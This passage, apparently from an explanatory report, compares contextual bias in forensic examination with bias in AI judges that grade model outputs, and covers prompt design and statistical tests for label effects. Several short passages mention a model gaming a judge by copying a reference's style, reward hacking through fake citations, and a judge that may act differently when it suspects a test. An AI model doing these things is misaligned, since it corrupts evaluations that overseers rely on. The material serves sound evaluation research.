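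Laboratories can also withhold too much. George Floyd died after a police officer knelt on his neck. The forensic pathologist who examined him declined to watch the video before the autopsy, to avoid bias. Freeman and Strömmer (2021), in *Letter to the Editor re: Dror and Kukucka*, objected that the circumstances of a sudden death in custody are a pivotal starting point for the autopsy. Floyd's body showed fentanyl and heart disease but no overt airway injury consistent with strangulation, so a pathologist who ignored the restraint could easily have been misled.

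Freeman and Strömmer suggested finding the details that really are dangerous by imagining the same events with different people. Suppose a large man who was not a police officer had knelt on the neck of a handcuffed woman for the same length of time. If the pathologist would then reach a different conclusion about the cause of death, the identities are influencing the conclusion when they shouldn't.

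### The case for telling examiners more

Some researchers think that examiners should know more about a case. Curley, Munro and colleagues, in *Assessing cognitive bias in forensic decisions* (2020), point out that samples in real casework match more often than not, so context that pushes an examiner towards a match will often push towards the right answer. They also cite a concern that an examiner who knows nothing about the case may run the wrong tests. To avoid this second problem, a case manager who knows the case can choose the tests and a different person can interpret them.

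The first argument is partly right, but context can make the examiner more accurate and the court less accurate, which Thompson and others call the criminalist's paradox. Thompson modelled this with data from a large study of fingerprint examiners. In his model, an examiner declares a match when two prints look similar enough to pass a threshold. At the threshold that best fitted the study, a declared match was about 500 times as likely for prints from the same source as for prints from different sources. If a confession led the examiner to lower the threshold by a quarter of a standard deviation, that figure would fall to about 250, and if by a full standard deviation, to about 39. The examiner would identify more of the guilty, but each match would be weaker evidence, and a jury that also heard the confession would have no way of knowing that.

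Thompson then modeled a simplified court that hears one eyewitness and receives one fingerprint report from this examiner. When he lowered the thresholds for both matches and exclusions by one standard deviation, convictions of guilty suspects rose from 62.4% to 74.4%, and convictions of innocent ones from 1.6% to 6.3%. Most of the extra false convictions come from inconclusive reports on people the examiner would previously have excluded, and few come from false matches. This is because Thompson assumed that the court convicts half of the suspects whom the eyewitness identifies but whose fingerprint report is inconclusive. That assumption strongly affects the size of the increase but not the loss of evidential strength.

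The exception in Thompson's model is when 90% of the suspects are guilty. Lower thresholds then give better results overall, even if one false conviction counts as much as ten false acquittals. He still opposes adjusting thresholds case by case, because examiners usually hear only the police account of the other evidence and because the innocent suspects bear the risk. Sikorski and Gebharter (2025) draw a more general lesson in *The Criminalist's Paradox as a Counterexample to the Principle of Total Evidence*, where they use the paradox to argue against the philosophical rule that an inference should take all relevant information into account.

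David Kaye adds a practical reason in *More on Task Relevance in Forensic Tests* (2015). If hair examiners know about the rest of the case, a study of their accuracy can't establish how much of that accuracy comes from examining the hair.

Both replies apply to AI graders. If the company knows that its newest model is usually faithful, it can combine that record with the judge's verdict afterwards, in a calculation it can inspect. If the judge has already used the model's name, the company can't tell how much of the score came from the summary, and the judge's good results on familiar models may not carry over to an unfamiliar one. But many grading pipelines have no equivalent of the jury that combines the evidence in court. Where the judge's score is final, withholding a good predictor can lower average accuracy unless the developer adds it back later.

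### Rating each item

Kaye also noticed a gap in the Commission's position. It doesn't cover information that helps the examiner a little and carries a serious risk of bias. LSU-Expanded, a general version of linear sequential unmasking that Dror and Kukucka published in 2021, deals with such cases by grading each item on three criteria:

- **Biasing power** is how strongly the item pushes the examiner towards a particular conclusion.
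- **Objectivity** is how little room the item leaves for different readings. In the identification of bodies from their teeth, a photograph is often more objective than a dental chart, according to *Operation makalu air crash*.
- **Relevance** is how essential the item is to the task. The materials in a dead person's fillings matter more for identification than a history of gum disease.

On the worksheet that Quigley-McBride and colleagues designed, a case manager or an examiner scores each item from 1 to 5 on each criterion, explains the scores and writes down a plan for limiting the item's influence. High scores are bad throughout, so the worksheet paper's tables of examples use "subjectivity" and "irrelevance" for the last two. These are some of its suggested scores:

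| Item | Biasing power | Subjectivity | Irrelevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample from the crime scene | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Suspect's reference sample | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Rankings from a fingerprint database search | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Another examiner's decision | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Suspect's confession | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Knowledge that the result is key to someone's case | 5 | 1 | 5 |

The reference sample (the suspect's print) has the same biasing power as another examiner's decision, but its irrelevance score is 1 instead of 5. The laboratory can therefore withhold the decision altogether but can only delay the sample. Quigley-McBride and colleagues suggest that laboratories might set cut-off scores and never pass on an item that exceeds them. A cut-off for biasing power alone would be a mistake, because any cut-off low enough to stop the other examiner's decision would also stop the reference sample.

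The scores are informed judgments, and some rest on little evidence. The 5 for a confession's biasing power is based on two studies, one of novices comparing handwriting and one of polygraph examiners. Scores also vary by discipline. The type of crime is very relevant to a bloodstain pattern analyst but irrelevant to a fingerprint examiner.

### A grading prompt on the worksheet

Suppose the company asks its judge only whether the article supports every statement in the summary. A developer could fill in the worksheet like this. The scores are illustrative, and a different question would change several of them.

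| Item in the prompt | Biasing power | Subjectivity | Irrelevance | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question (the user's request for a summary) | 2 | 2 | 3 | Leave out, unless the judge must also check that the summary follows the request |
| Answer (the summary) | 2 | 3 | 1 | Show, without labels or notes about its quality |
| Source document (the article) | 1 | 2 | 1 | Show |
| Rubric | 3 | 3 | 1 | Show, and check it for gaps |
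| Reference answer (an editor's summary) | 4 | 3 | 4 | Withhold |
| Name of the model that wrote the summary | 4 | 2 | 5 | Withhold |
| Earlier score | 4 | 3 | 5 | Withhold |
| Purpose of the evaluation (the launch decision) | 3 | 3 | 5 | Withhold |

Freeman and Strömmer's exercise helps with the irrelevance column. The developer imagines changing one item while everything else stays the same, and asks whether the correct verdict should change. It should change if the article is different, but not if only the model name or launch date is. A summary by a different editor shouldn't change it either, because the editor's choices don't affect whether the article supports a statement.

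Biasing power is harder to guess, since the same label moved some judges by dozens of points and others hardly at all. A developer can measure it on the judge in question instead of guessing a score. Published experiments can inform the decisions about the source, the reference and the rubric. They suggest that leaving out the wrong item can do at least as much damage as a biasing label.

### Judges without the source

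In one example, a user wanted to know how much people typically pay to build another storey onto their home. An AI system retrieved three passages, one of which gave a range of prices per square foot, but answered that it couldn't determine the cost. A judge that read only this answer found nothing wrong with it in three runs. The same judge flagged the error when it also had the passages.

The example comes from *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026), which varied what a judge saw on seven public datasets while keeping the model and the rest of the prompt the same. Other benchmarks, such as ContextualJudgeBench, include the evidence as a fixed part of each task, so they can't measure what it contributes.

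The cleanest comparison uses 1,100 claims from LLM-AggreFact, a collection where people labelled whether a source document supports each claim. Kumar and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of bad items a judge flags and the share of good items it leaves alone. Guessing scores 0.5. Three judges (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8) scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the document and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. Every judge scored far higher with the document than any judge did without it, even though the most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest.

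Without the source, a judge can still use what it learned in training, but it can't know what a particular unpublished report contains. This would be true even of a future model that knew more.

The benefit was sometimes small. When judges checked answers in dialogues from HaluEval, a set of correct and deliberately false answers, giving them the source raised balanced accuracy only from 0.614 to 0.639. On summaries of long documents, it rose from 0.689 to 0.700. In these cases the judge apparently had the evidence but couldn't use it well.

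The grader also needs the right source. On a set of answers to factual questions, Kumar and colleagues gave the judge a document that belonged to a different question. Its false complaints rose from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer, compared with 7.5 when it had the correct source. Adding up to ten irrelevant documents to the correct source did much less harm, reducing the share of errors found by two to five points. Giving the judge only the three source sentences nearest to each claim, about 11% of the text, preserved 98% of its ability to find errors, although false complaints rose slightly. When a developer is unsure whether a passage belongs, including it looks safer than leaving it out.

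These figures are more trustworthy than the theory behind them. Kumar and colleagues derived their predictions from cybernetics, the study of how machines and organisms regulate themselves, and wrote down 83 testable clauses before the relevant runs. Of the 81 they tested, 32 met their standard and 50 went in the predicted direction. Most of the theory's quantitative predictions failed. They kept the record in a private repository, so outsiders can't confirm the timing, and they didn't correct for the number of comparisons. These problems cast little doubt on a 20-point gap that appears with three judges and in the same direction in all eleven parts of LLM-AggreFact, but they are a good reason not to use the theory to predict the size of the gap on a new task.

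### Reference answers

Many developers already have a correct answer for each test question, and it is tempting to show it to the judge. Whether that helps depends on how many correct answers there are. Kumar and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash different combinations of source and reference for two tasks, finding errors in news summaries and checking answers to questions with a single correct answer. The figures are balanced accuracies:

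| What the judge saw besides the answer | News summaries | Single-answer questions |
|---|---|---|
| Neither source nor reference | 0.565 | 0.645 |
| Reference only | 0.552 | 0.919 |
| Source only | 0.769 | 0.852 |
| Source and reference | 0.618 | 0.903 |

On the news summaries, adding a correct reference next to the article undid most of the article's benefit. The article had raised precision, the share of the judge's complaints that pointed to a real error, from 0.544 to 0.739. Adding the reference lowered it to 0.579, erasing 82% of the gain. The judge found slightly more of the errors with the reference, but it also flagged 70% of the correct sentences, up from 31%.

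This is probably because two good summaries of an article include different facts. If the judge checks a sentence against the reference and doesn't find it there, it marks the sentence as unsupported, even if the article supports it. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the judge relies on the reference because two short texts are easier to compare than a summary and a long article, but they didn't test this.

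The result for news summaries comes from one judge and one dataset, and Kumar and colleagues used another language model to decide whether each complaint matched an error that people had marked. Repeated runs gave nearly the same figures. References help on single-answer questions partly because a correct answer more or less repeats the reference. But the judge also caught more of the false answers with the reference (88%) than with the source (85%), so the benefit seems real.

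*Curse of Knowledge* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that the same reference can help a judge compare ordinary answers but mislead it when the worse answer imitates the reference. The main test used 1,056 pairs of answers, one better and one worse, from 12 kinds of task. With a reference, DeepSeek-V3 picked the better answer in 74.0% of pairs, compared with 69.2% without one, and the five other judges also improved. Li and colleagues then had another model rewrite the worse answers to imitate features of the reference without changing the answers' meaning. On these pairs, the reference lowered DeepSeek-V3's accuracy by 1.7 points.

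That is a small loss, and the rewritten answers were designed to cause it. More targeted changes worked better. Li and colleagues distinguish two ways a reference misleads a judge. In format bias, the judge rewards an answer for looking like the reference, for instance by using the same stock phrases from mathematical proofs. In solution fixation, the judge penalises a valid answer that uses a different method. Attacks based on solution fixation succeeded more than 45% of the time against QwQ-32B, a reasoning model. In the writing and role-playing tasks, an attack counted as a success whenever the score rose by a set amount, so some successes may have come from ordinary inconsistency in scoring.

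Developers should take format bias seriously when they use such a judge to train a model, because the training can reward the model for copying the reference's style. For a one-off evaluation of ordinary answers to questions with one correct answer, the evidence favours including the reference.

### Rubrics

A rubric specifies what the judge should look for, so it is hard to leave out. Kumar and colleagues tested its contribution on 166 answers by including or withholding the question, the source and a list of requirements in every combination. For the language-model judge, the increase in errors found came entirely from the source. The list of requirements reduced false complaints the most, by about 3.6 per error-free answer. The question helped with neither. They chose this analysis after a broader one, which they had committed to in advance, failed to support their prediction.

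More detail doesn't always help the judge. On IFEval, a benchmark of instructions whose requirements a program can check, giving the judge a list of 25 requirement types raised the share of violations it found by 7.7 percentage points, but also raised its false alarm rate by 19 points.

In Li and colleagues' experiments, rubrics changed accuracy on ordinary pairs by −0.3 to +3.3 points, depending on the judge. They describe two problems that rubrics can cause. A judge may overlook a fault that the rubric doesn't mention but that it would have noticed without one, which they call a criteria loophole. A judge may also give similar scores on every criterion, so that a well-written but inaccurate summary gets good marks for accuracy too. The second problem resembles contextual bias, because the judge's impression of the style affects the accuracy score despite being irrelevant to it. Asking about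 each criterion in a separate call, with only the material for that criterion, should reduce this problem, though neither group tested it.

### When a model acts on the verdict

A judge that lacks essential information can do more than give a wrong score. Many systems return the judge's comments to the model that wrote the answer and ask it to revise. Kumar and colleagues tried this with 1,080 IFEval responses, which had to satisfy 1,664 constraints in all, and used a program to check the revisions:

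| Feedback for the model | Constraints satisfied |
|---|---|
| Before revision | 84% |
| Comments from a judge that saw only the response | 70% |
| No comments, only an instruction to revise | 87% |
| Comments from a judge that also saw the instructions | 88% |
| An exact list of the constraints that failed | 90% |

The uninformed judge's comments led the model to fix 90 constraints and break 331. Without comments, the model fixed 98 and broke 56. Of the 331 broken constraints, 185 were ones the judge had wrongly reported as failures, and the rest were broken by edits meant to fix something else. In a smaller test that repeated the process, the share of satisfied constraints fell from 85% to 68% over three rounds.

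Few developers would hide the whole task from a judge, so the drop to 70% is an extreme case. They are more likely to show the judge the user's request but omit the rules in the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model. Kumar and colleagues imitated this in an exploratory run on 300 responses by removing the constraints from the request the judge saw. The judge's comments still lowered the share of satisfied constraints by 8 points.

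Giving the judge everything didn't guarantee an improvement, because a grader also has to be good enough to use the information. The informed judge barely beat the plain instruction to revise, and in a smaller run it did slightly worse. On arithmetic problems, comments from Gemini lowered the share of correct solutions from 88% to 86% even though Gemini had seen the problems, while comments from an equally informed Claude Haiku 4.5 raised the share by about 6 points.

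### Questions without a clear boundary

The Commission could define relevance because a fingerprint examiner answers a narrow question with an accepted method. A developer who asks a judge "Is this answer good?" has neither a narrow question nor an accepted method. Suppose a user asks how to treat a fever. The user's age is irrelevant to whether the answer agrees with a medical leaflet, but essential to whether it is safe for that user. Whether the user is a doctor matters if "good" includes being easy to understand. So two reasonable developers could fill in the worksheet differently without either making a mistake.

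The formal test also fits text badly. Models have different styles, so a model's name changes which words a reader should expect, whether or not the summary is faithful. The definition, strictly applied, therefore makes the name relevant. The name can also carry useful information about errors. If a model often invents dates, a judge with that information has a reason to check its dates more closely. The company could get most of that benefit without the name by adding "check every date" to the rubric for all models.

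Forensic science has a similar difficulty with its more open questions. In the survey of 183 analysts, crime scene investigators, whose task is to gather information, disagreed about relevance more than any other group. The dispute over George Floyd's autopsy concerned a cause of death, which a pathologist can't always determine from the body alone. An open-ended grading task may be most like one of these cases, and an overseer of AI agents has to judge whether an action is safe, which can be an even broader question.

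A developer can recover some of the fingerprint examiner's advantage by asking separately whether the article supports the summary, whether the summary follows the request and whether a child could understand it. It is fairly clear what the judge needs to see to answer each question. However, the judge may miss any quality that the developer forgot to ask about. Someone also has to decide how much each answer counts, which depends on what the company wants from its summaries.

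## Measuring what one piece of context does

To measure an item's biasing power for the worksheet, a developer can have the same judge grade the same summary twice, once with the item and once without. Unlike a human examiner, the judge will have no memory of the first grading. Dror and Charlton's experiment depended on examiners not recognising prints they had examined before. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay scoring with over 100,000 scoring events, had every judge score every essay repeatedly, which it describes as impossible with human raters.

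Each version of the prompt needs a new call, because otherwise the earlier verdict is still in the context window. If the service stores its replies, repeating a prompt returns the old verdict and makes the judge look perfectly consistent.

### Setting up the comparison

The developer first collects the answers and does not regenerate, edit or drop any once grading has begun. If the two conditions contain different answers, the difference between the answers can be mistaken for an effect of context. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026), the wording of the instructions seemed to change how models treated applicants of different races, but the effect disappeared when the comparison used the same applications for each wording.

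Someone should also read the answers before freezing them. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) describes a set of Turkish and English test items for which a language model wrote the false answers. A length limit silently cut some of those answers to a few words, and the broken items produced a statistically robust 32-point difference between the languages.

The judge then grades every answer in five runs. For the company with the news summaries, the prompts could differ in one line:

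| Run | Line added to the prompt |
|---|---|
| No label | None |
| True label | Our newest model wrote the summary. |
| Swapped label | Our oldest model wrote the summary. |
| Meaningless label | The summary is item number 4417. |
| No label, repeated | None |

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, used the first four conditions on a set of 1,000 summaries, some by language models and some by older systems that extract sentences from the source. They call a judge cue-invariant if

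p(verdict | texts, label) = p(verdict | texts)

for any label that isn't evidence. They require the judge's explanations to stay stable as well.

Comparing the true label with the swapped one isolates the effect of the label's content, because the two lines have the same form and nearly the same length. Comparing the meaningless label with no label measures the effect of adding any line at all, a control that the experiment on stated consequences lacked. Tapwal and colleagues used a credible-looking but uninformative badge as their meaningless label. An item number is a safer choice, because such a badge could impress a judge by itself.

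It helps to save the exact prompts. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) regraded 500 citations from byte-identical copies of the original prompt files, so a difference in how a program assembled the prompts couldn't explain a changed verdict. The developer should also mix runs from different conditions in random order, so that if the company hosting the model alters it halfway through the test, the change affects every condition about equally.

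Researchers should fix the labels, the number of answers and the statistical test before the first run. Thomas, Gligoric and Shah (2026) warn in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* that a researcher can adjust prompts and settings until the desired result appears. The temptation is greater than with human participants because each attempt with a language model costs very little.

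### Counting the changed verdicts

Suppose the judge passes or fails 500 answers, with these invented results:

| | Pass with the label | Fail with the label |
|---|---|---|
| **Pass without the label** | 280 | 40 |
| **Fail without the label** | 15 | 165 |

Let v_i be the verdict on answer i without the label and w_i the verdict with it, where a pass is 1 and a fail is 0. For N answers, the two basic measures are

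verdict shift = (100 / N) × Σ (w_i − v_i)

flip rate = (100 / N) × Σ |w_i − v_i|

The verdict shift counts each change from fail to pass as +1 and each change from pass to fail as −1, then divides the total by the number of answers. Here it is (15 − 40) / 500, or −5 points, and the pass rate falls from 64% to 59%. The flip rate counts changes in either direction, so it is (15 + 40) / 500, or 11%. Because opposite flips cancel in the verdict shift, 28 flips one way and 27 the other would have shifted it by only 0.2 points, with the same 11% flip rate.

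McNemar's test shows whether the shift could be luck. It ignores the 445 answers whose verdicts stayed the same, because they carry no information about direction. If the label favoured neither verdict, each of the 55 flips would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. With b answers that pass only without the label and c that pass only with it, the statistic is

(b − c)² / (b + c) = (40 − 15)² / (40 + 15) = 625 / 55 ≈ 11.4

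Coin tosses would produce a value above 3.84 about 5% of the time, and one of 11.4 or higher less than once in a thousand. With only a few flips, it is better to calculate the coin-toss probability exactly.

Comparing item by item makes the test much more sensitive. If the company had graded 500 summaries with the label and a different 500 without it, a gap at least as large as the one between 59% and 64% would appear by chance about one time in ten. Sample size still matters, because with 100 summaries and the same proportions, eight verdicts would flip one way and three the other, giving a statistic of only 2.3.

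Whether a net change in verdicts is statistically significant also depends on how many verdicts flipped in the opposite direction. Gupta and colleagues report a McNemar p-value below 0.01 for a 6-point drop in Qwen's unsafe verdicts (nine of 150 answers). A p-value that low is possible only if at most one answer flipped the other way. If 30 verdicts had changed to produce the same net drop of about nine, the result would not have been significant.

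A small net shift can also hide many changed decisions that partly cancel out. In the loan experiment by Arcuschin and colleagues, the 3.7-point effect of religion was a net change of about 93 applications in 2,500. Their p-value of roughly one in a million corresponds to a McNemar statistic of about 24, which implies that around 350 decisions (14%) changed, about 220 towards approval and 130 away from it.

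Some measures count only movement in the expected direction. Tapwal and colleagues calculate how much more often a judge picks the summary that the label favours, and replace any negative result with zero. If a label has no effect, chance will still move some judges slightly towards it and others slightly away, so the average after this replacement will be above zero, while the average signed shift should be close to zero.

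A developer who tests many labels will also find some effects by chance. Arcuschin and colleagues corrected for this by dividing the usual 5% significance threshold by the number of concepts they tested (a Bonferroni correction). The shift in the constructed example would remain significant even if the developer had tested 50 labels.

A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that the label is harmless. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* used a better standard, setting in advance the largest effect that would count as negligible (0.09 rating points for one measure) and then testing whether the data could rule out anything larger. In the constructed example, the 95% interval for the shift runs from about −2 to −8 points, so a company that cares about a 3-point change still doesn't know whether the label causes one that large.

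### How much changes by chance

Language models usually generate text with some randomness, so a judge can give different verdicts on identical prompts. A setting called temperature controls that randomness. Lowering it to zero reduces the variation but doesn't always remove it on hosted models.

The repeated unlabelled run measures how often verdicts change by chance. Suppose it changes 6% of the verdicts, or 30 of the 500. Chance changes are about equally likely in either direction, so we would expect about 15 each way. Subtracting 15 from each side of the labelled comparison leaves 25 answers that went from pass to fail and none that went from fail to pass. The label therefore accounts for about 5 of the 11 points in the flip rate. The verdict shift of −5 points needs no correction, because chance flips cancel out on average.

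This calculation doesn't identify the 25 answers, and other mixtures of label effects and chance could produce the same totals. The 6% is also an estimate, based on 30 flips in 500 answers, and the true rate could plausibly be from 4% to 8%.

The subtraction also assumes that the judge is equally inconsistent with and without the label. To avoid this assumption, the developer can repeat the labelled run too. Suppose the judge passes answer i with probability p_i without the label and q_i with it, and the calls are independent. The expected flip rates, as proportions, are then the averages over all answers of

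- 2p_i(1 − p_i) between two unlabelled runs,
- 2q_i(1 − q_i) between two labelled runs, and
- p_i(1 − q_i) + q_i(1 − p_i) between an unlabelled and a labelled run.

Subtracting the mean of the two rerun rates from the last rate gives the average of (p_i − q_i)². This average is zero only if the label changes no answer's chance of passing, because opposite effects can't cancel. It can therefore detect a label that helps some answers and hurts others equally, which McNemar's test would miss.

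Chance variation differs greatly between judges. In a repeat test in *Evidence Sufficiency and Model Comparisons in MexRegQA* (2026), a benchmark of questions about Mexican regulations, no verdicts flipped. By contrast, *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) used 37,448 queries and a baseline for the judges' uncertainty to re-examine evidence that judges prefer their own answers, and only 51% of the initial findings remained statistically significant.

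Many experiments on context don't include a rerun of the same prompt. Gupta and colleagues report none for their plain prompt, and Arcuschin and colleagues collected one response per version of each application, so the 14% of loan decisions that changed includes an unknown amount of ordinary inconsistency. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) did measure how well judges repeated their own scores, and used that as the baseline for how they responded to a change in the direction of the rating scale.

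Repeated calls help estimate p_i and q_i, but they don't count as additional answers. Suppose the judge in the constructed example always repeats itself exactly, and the developer runs both conditions ten times. If the developer treats every call as a separate observation, the 40 and 15 flips become 400 and 150, and McNemar's statistic rises from 11.4 to about 114. Yet the developer has learned nothing new about how the judge treats answers of this kind, because there are still only 500 of them.

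The right approach is to average the calls for each answer and then compare the 500 pairs of averages. McNemar's test doesn't work with averages, but other paired tests do, such as the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. Averaging also hides disagreement between runs, as Arawjo (2026) points out in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, so his software reports the variation for each item alongside the means.

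Even separate answers may not be independent. If the 500 answers are five attempts at each of 100 questions, a label that sways the judge on one confusing question could flip all five verdicts, so the analysis should treat each question, not each answer, as the unit. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) used a question-clustered bootstrap, which repeatedly draws whole questions at random and recalculates the result to see how much it varies. This method is less reliable with few questions, and Arawjo warns against bootstrap intervals for samples under 100, based on his simulations.

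### Scales with a floor and a ceiling

Scores are more informative than pass-or-fail verdicts, but they can produce an apparent bias of their own. Suppose the company's judge scores summaries from 1 to 10, and the sentence "A senior editor liked this summary" improves its impression of every summary by two points. Model A writes better summaries than model B:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
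| Impression without the sentence | 9 | 5 |
| Impression with the sentence | 11 | 7 |
| Score without the sentence | 9 | 5 |
| Score with the sentence | 10 | 7 |
| Apparent effect of the sentence | +1 | +2 |

The judge treats the two models identically, but model A's score reaches the top of the scale, so it can't rise by the full amount. This makes the judge appear to give model B twice as much credit for the editor's approval.

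*LLM GerryMandering* (2026) demonstrates the problem with simulated data in which the influences on a score only add up. After the scores were rounded to an answer scale with a floor and a ceiling, a test for interactions (cases where one influence changes the effect of another) detected them more often than its nominal 5% rate in 19 of 20 settings. The paper reasonably treats these interactions as real on the answer scale. If the company bases its launch decision on the printed scores, model B does gain more from the sentence, but that isn't evidence that the judge favours model B.

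Irrelevant text can create a false pattern even if it favours nobody. Suppose a paragraph adds random error to a judge's scores on a 1-to-10 scale, pushing them two points too high half the time and two points too low the other half. Because scores can't go beyond the ends of the scale, an answer that deserves a 10 gets a 10 or an 8, averaging 9, and an answer that deserves a 1 gets a 1 or a 3, averaging 2. The judge then seems harsher on the best work and softer on the worst. A meaningless label of similar length should produce much the same pattern, which is another reason to include one.

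Real judges sometimes score close to the limits of their scale. When the judges in *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* could see the correct answer, they gave correct responses an average of 4.90 out of 5. Labels could raise that average by only 0.1 points but lower it by almost 4, so finding that negative labels have larger effects than positive ones would mean very little.

Judges can also differ in their baseline scores. *CoMPASS* (2026) measures how far chatbots reinforce users' one-sided attachments to them by subtracting scores in control conversations from scores in test conversations. One judge gave the controls an average of 0.289. The other rarely gave a zero and averaged 1.207 on the same controls. The difference between test and control scores was negative in one of 24 comparisons with the first judge and in eight with the second, although both ranked the chatbots in almost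 the same order. This was probably because the second judge applied one clause of the rubric too broadly.

A judge that gives scores in a narrow range can look more resistant to irrelevant context than it is. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), human reviewers gave clearly rejected manuscripts an average of 3.4 and clearly accepted ones 6.8, while two language models that read the text without figures gave every group between 7.0 and 7.2. If a label didn't change such a judge's scores, that would be poor evidence of impartiality, because the quality of the manuscript barely changed them either. The frozen set should therefore include some answers known to be good and some known to be bad, to check that the judge can tell them apart.

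Statistical models can partly correct for the limits of a scale. *The As-If Machine* (2026), a study of people's attitudes to policy risks, used a Tobit model, which treats a 5 on a five-point scale as "5 or more". In its second experiment, where many participants chose the maximum, the Tobit model gave larger effects than an ordinary regression. Researchers can also compare odds instead of percentages. If a label multiplies the odds of a pass by 1.5, a pass rate of 50% rises to 60%, but one of 90% rises only to about 93%. *Difference in Differences, Ratio in Ratios, and Ratio in Odds Ratios* (Lee and Lee, 2025) reviews methods of this kind because subtracting one difference from another is problematic for limited outcomes.

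*Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that treating ranked categories as evenly spaced numbers distorts estimates in a way that more data can't fix. Each correction for this relies on an assumption about the impressions behind the scores, which nobody can observe. It is simpler to choose answers that score near the middle, and to distrust any difference between two groups when one group's scores are close to an end of the scale.

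### What the test leaves open

A verdict shift shows that the label changed the judge's behaviour, but not which verdict was right. The 25 additional failures in the constructed example would be an improvement if the judge had been too lenient without the label. To find out, people need to check only the 55 answers whose verdicts flipped. The other 445 verdicts may also be wrong, but they are the same with and without the label, so they don't affect the difference in accuracy. If the unlabelled verdict was right in 35 of the 55 cases and the labelled one in 20, the judge gave 15 fewer correct verdicts with the label, which lowered its accuracy by 3 percentage points.

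A second language model is a poor substitute for those people. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) uses raters from two model families and acknowledges that agreement between them doesn't put a limit on error, because both can make the same mistake.

Arawjo warns researchers never to run statistical tests directly on raw judge scores. In one of his demonstrations, a judge that had reached "substantial agreement" with people would still have produced a spurious finding. The warning applies when the company wants to say that one model's summaries are better than another's, but not to the McNemar test above, which concerns the judge's behaviour. Arawjo recommends prediction-powered inference, in which people grade a small sample and the researcher uses their grades to estimate the judge's bias and correct the final estimate. His software requires at least 15 human labels.

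The measured effect of a piece of context may also change over time. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, asked models from five providers to decide on investments in startups whose founders differed only in gender, origin and university, and repeated the audit three times over 13 months. A model with the same identifier had a significantly different pattern of bias a year later. Successors to retired models kept their predecessors' bias, but its size and form changed. Facchini recommends recording which model version produced each response and repeating the audit when the model changes.

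A developer can watch for such changes by regularly regrading a few fixed answers. In exploratory analyses, *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) found that about 24 answers were usually enough to check a judge that was working properly. However, this checks only ordinary scores. At a flip rate of 11%, a label would change only two or three verdicts in 24, so a new version needs the full test even if its ordinary scores look the same.

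Finally, the judge might recognise the test. Even without seeing the unlabelled prompt, it might find the labelled one suspicious, since a real grading request rarely mentions that an author is uneducated. A judge that suspects a bias test might ignore a label that would influence it in normal use. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* included disguised versions of its hiring task and questions about what the models thought the task was for. The answers to such questions are weak evidence, for the same reason that a model's explanations are. The company can reduce the risk by taking prompts from its actual grading system and changing only the line under test, so that little else distinguishes the test from the judge's usual work.

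## Removing information before grading

When a developer knows that a label affects a judge's grades, the obvious remedy is to remove the label from the prompt. Forensic laboratories have the same aim when they appoint a case manager to read the police file in the examiner's place.

### The case manager in a laboratory

Thompson (2011), in *What role should investigative facts play in the evaluation of scientific evidence?*, explains the idea with two imaginary laboratories. In one, named after the television series *CSI*, the same scientists work with detectives, sometimes help question suspects, and later interpret the tests. They know enough to choose useful tests, but they also know everything that could bias them. In the other, examiners compare anonymous samples and learn almost nothing else about the case. This protects them from bias, but they can't notice when the police have asked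 for the wrong test.

The case manager model divides the work between two people. The case manager talks to the police, helps decide which samples to collect and how to test them, and sees the whole file. The examiner gets the samples, the instructions and the few facts that bear on the examination, such as the surface a fingerprint came from. The examiner sends a written report to the case manager, who takes it to the investigators and explains what it means for the case.

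An examiner who needs another fact has to ask for it. The case manager can log the request, the reason, the answer and the time, so a later reviewer can see what the examiner knew when reaching each conclusion. In the Mayfield case, investigators had to reconstruct this afterwards.

Thompson collected notes by DNA analysts who had no case manager to filter out irrelevant information. In a California robbery case, one analyst wrote that the suspect was a known gang member who kept escaping charges, and that the prosecutor wanted to connect him to the scene with DNA. A case manager would have given the analyst only a bloodstain and a request for its DNA profile.

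The main drawback is that the procedure takes up a second person's time. *Developing Effective Methods for Addressing Contextual Bias in Forensic Science* (Thompson, 2018) reports on a project, funded by the US Department of Justice, to find out whether this and similar procedures are practical. Thompson's team interviewed 56 laboratory directors and section heads from 11 agencies in North America, Europe, Australia and New Zealand. Some managers dismissed as impractical procedures that other laboratories were already using. In some disciplines, the laboratories got through cases faster because examiners no longer spent time on irrelevant details. Thompson gives no figures for the time saved or for extra staff, and he had himself recommended the case manager model seven years earlier.

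The project also tested 46 bloodstain examiners on 12 patterns made in a laboratory by known methods. The examiners had surprising difficulty telling the true cause of a pattern from a plausible alternative. Other scientific findings and facts from the investigation influenced their interpretations, although a colleague's reported opinion didn't. So the kind of information a case manager would hold back affects at least this kind of examination.

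In a 2016 survey of US laboratory directors, 174 of 488 replied. Most respondents saw contextual bias as a potential problem, but most had not yet introduced procedures to manage it. Directors who worry about bias were probably more likely to answer, so the true share of laboratories with such procedures may have been even lower. Researchers at CSAFE, a US centre for forensic statistics, suggest that a laboratory that can't spare a case manager can at least restrict access to its records by job role.

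### Four ways to keep an item from a grader

In an AI pipeline, a program can do the case manager's job at almost no cost. The developer still has to choose how to keep information from the judge, and some methods are much more effective than others.

The weakest method is to leave the irrelevant information in the prompt and tell the judge to ignore it. With people, this relies on willpower. Thompson describes an experiment in which shoppers compared four pairs of socks and tended to prefer whichever pair was furthest to the right. When the researchers asked about the position, the shoppers denied that it had mattered and praised the socks.

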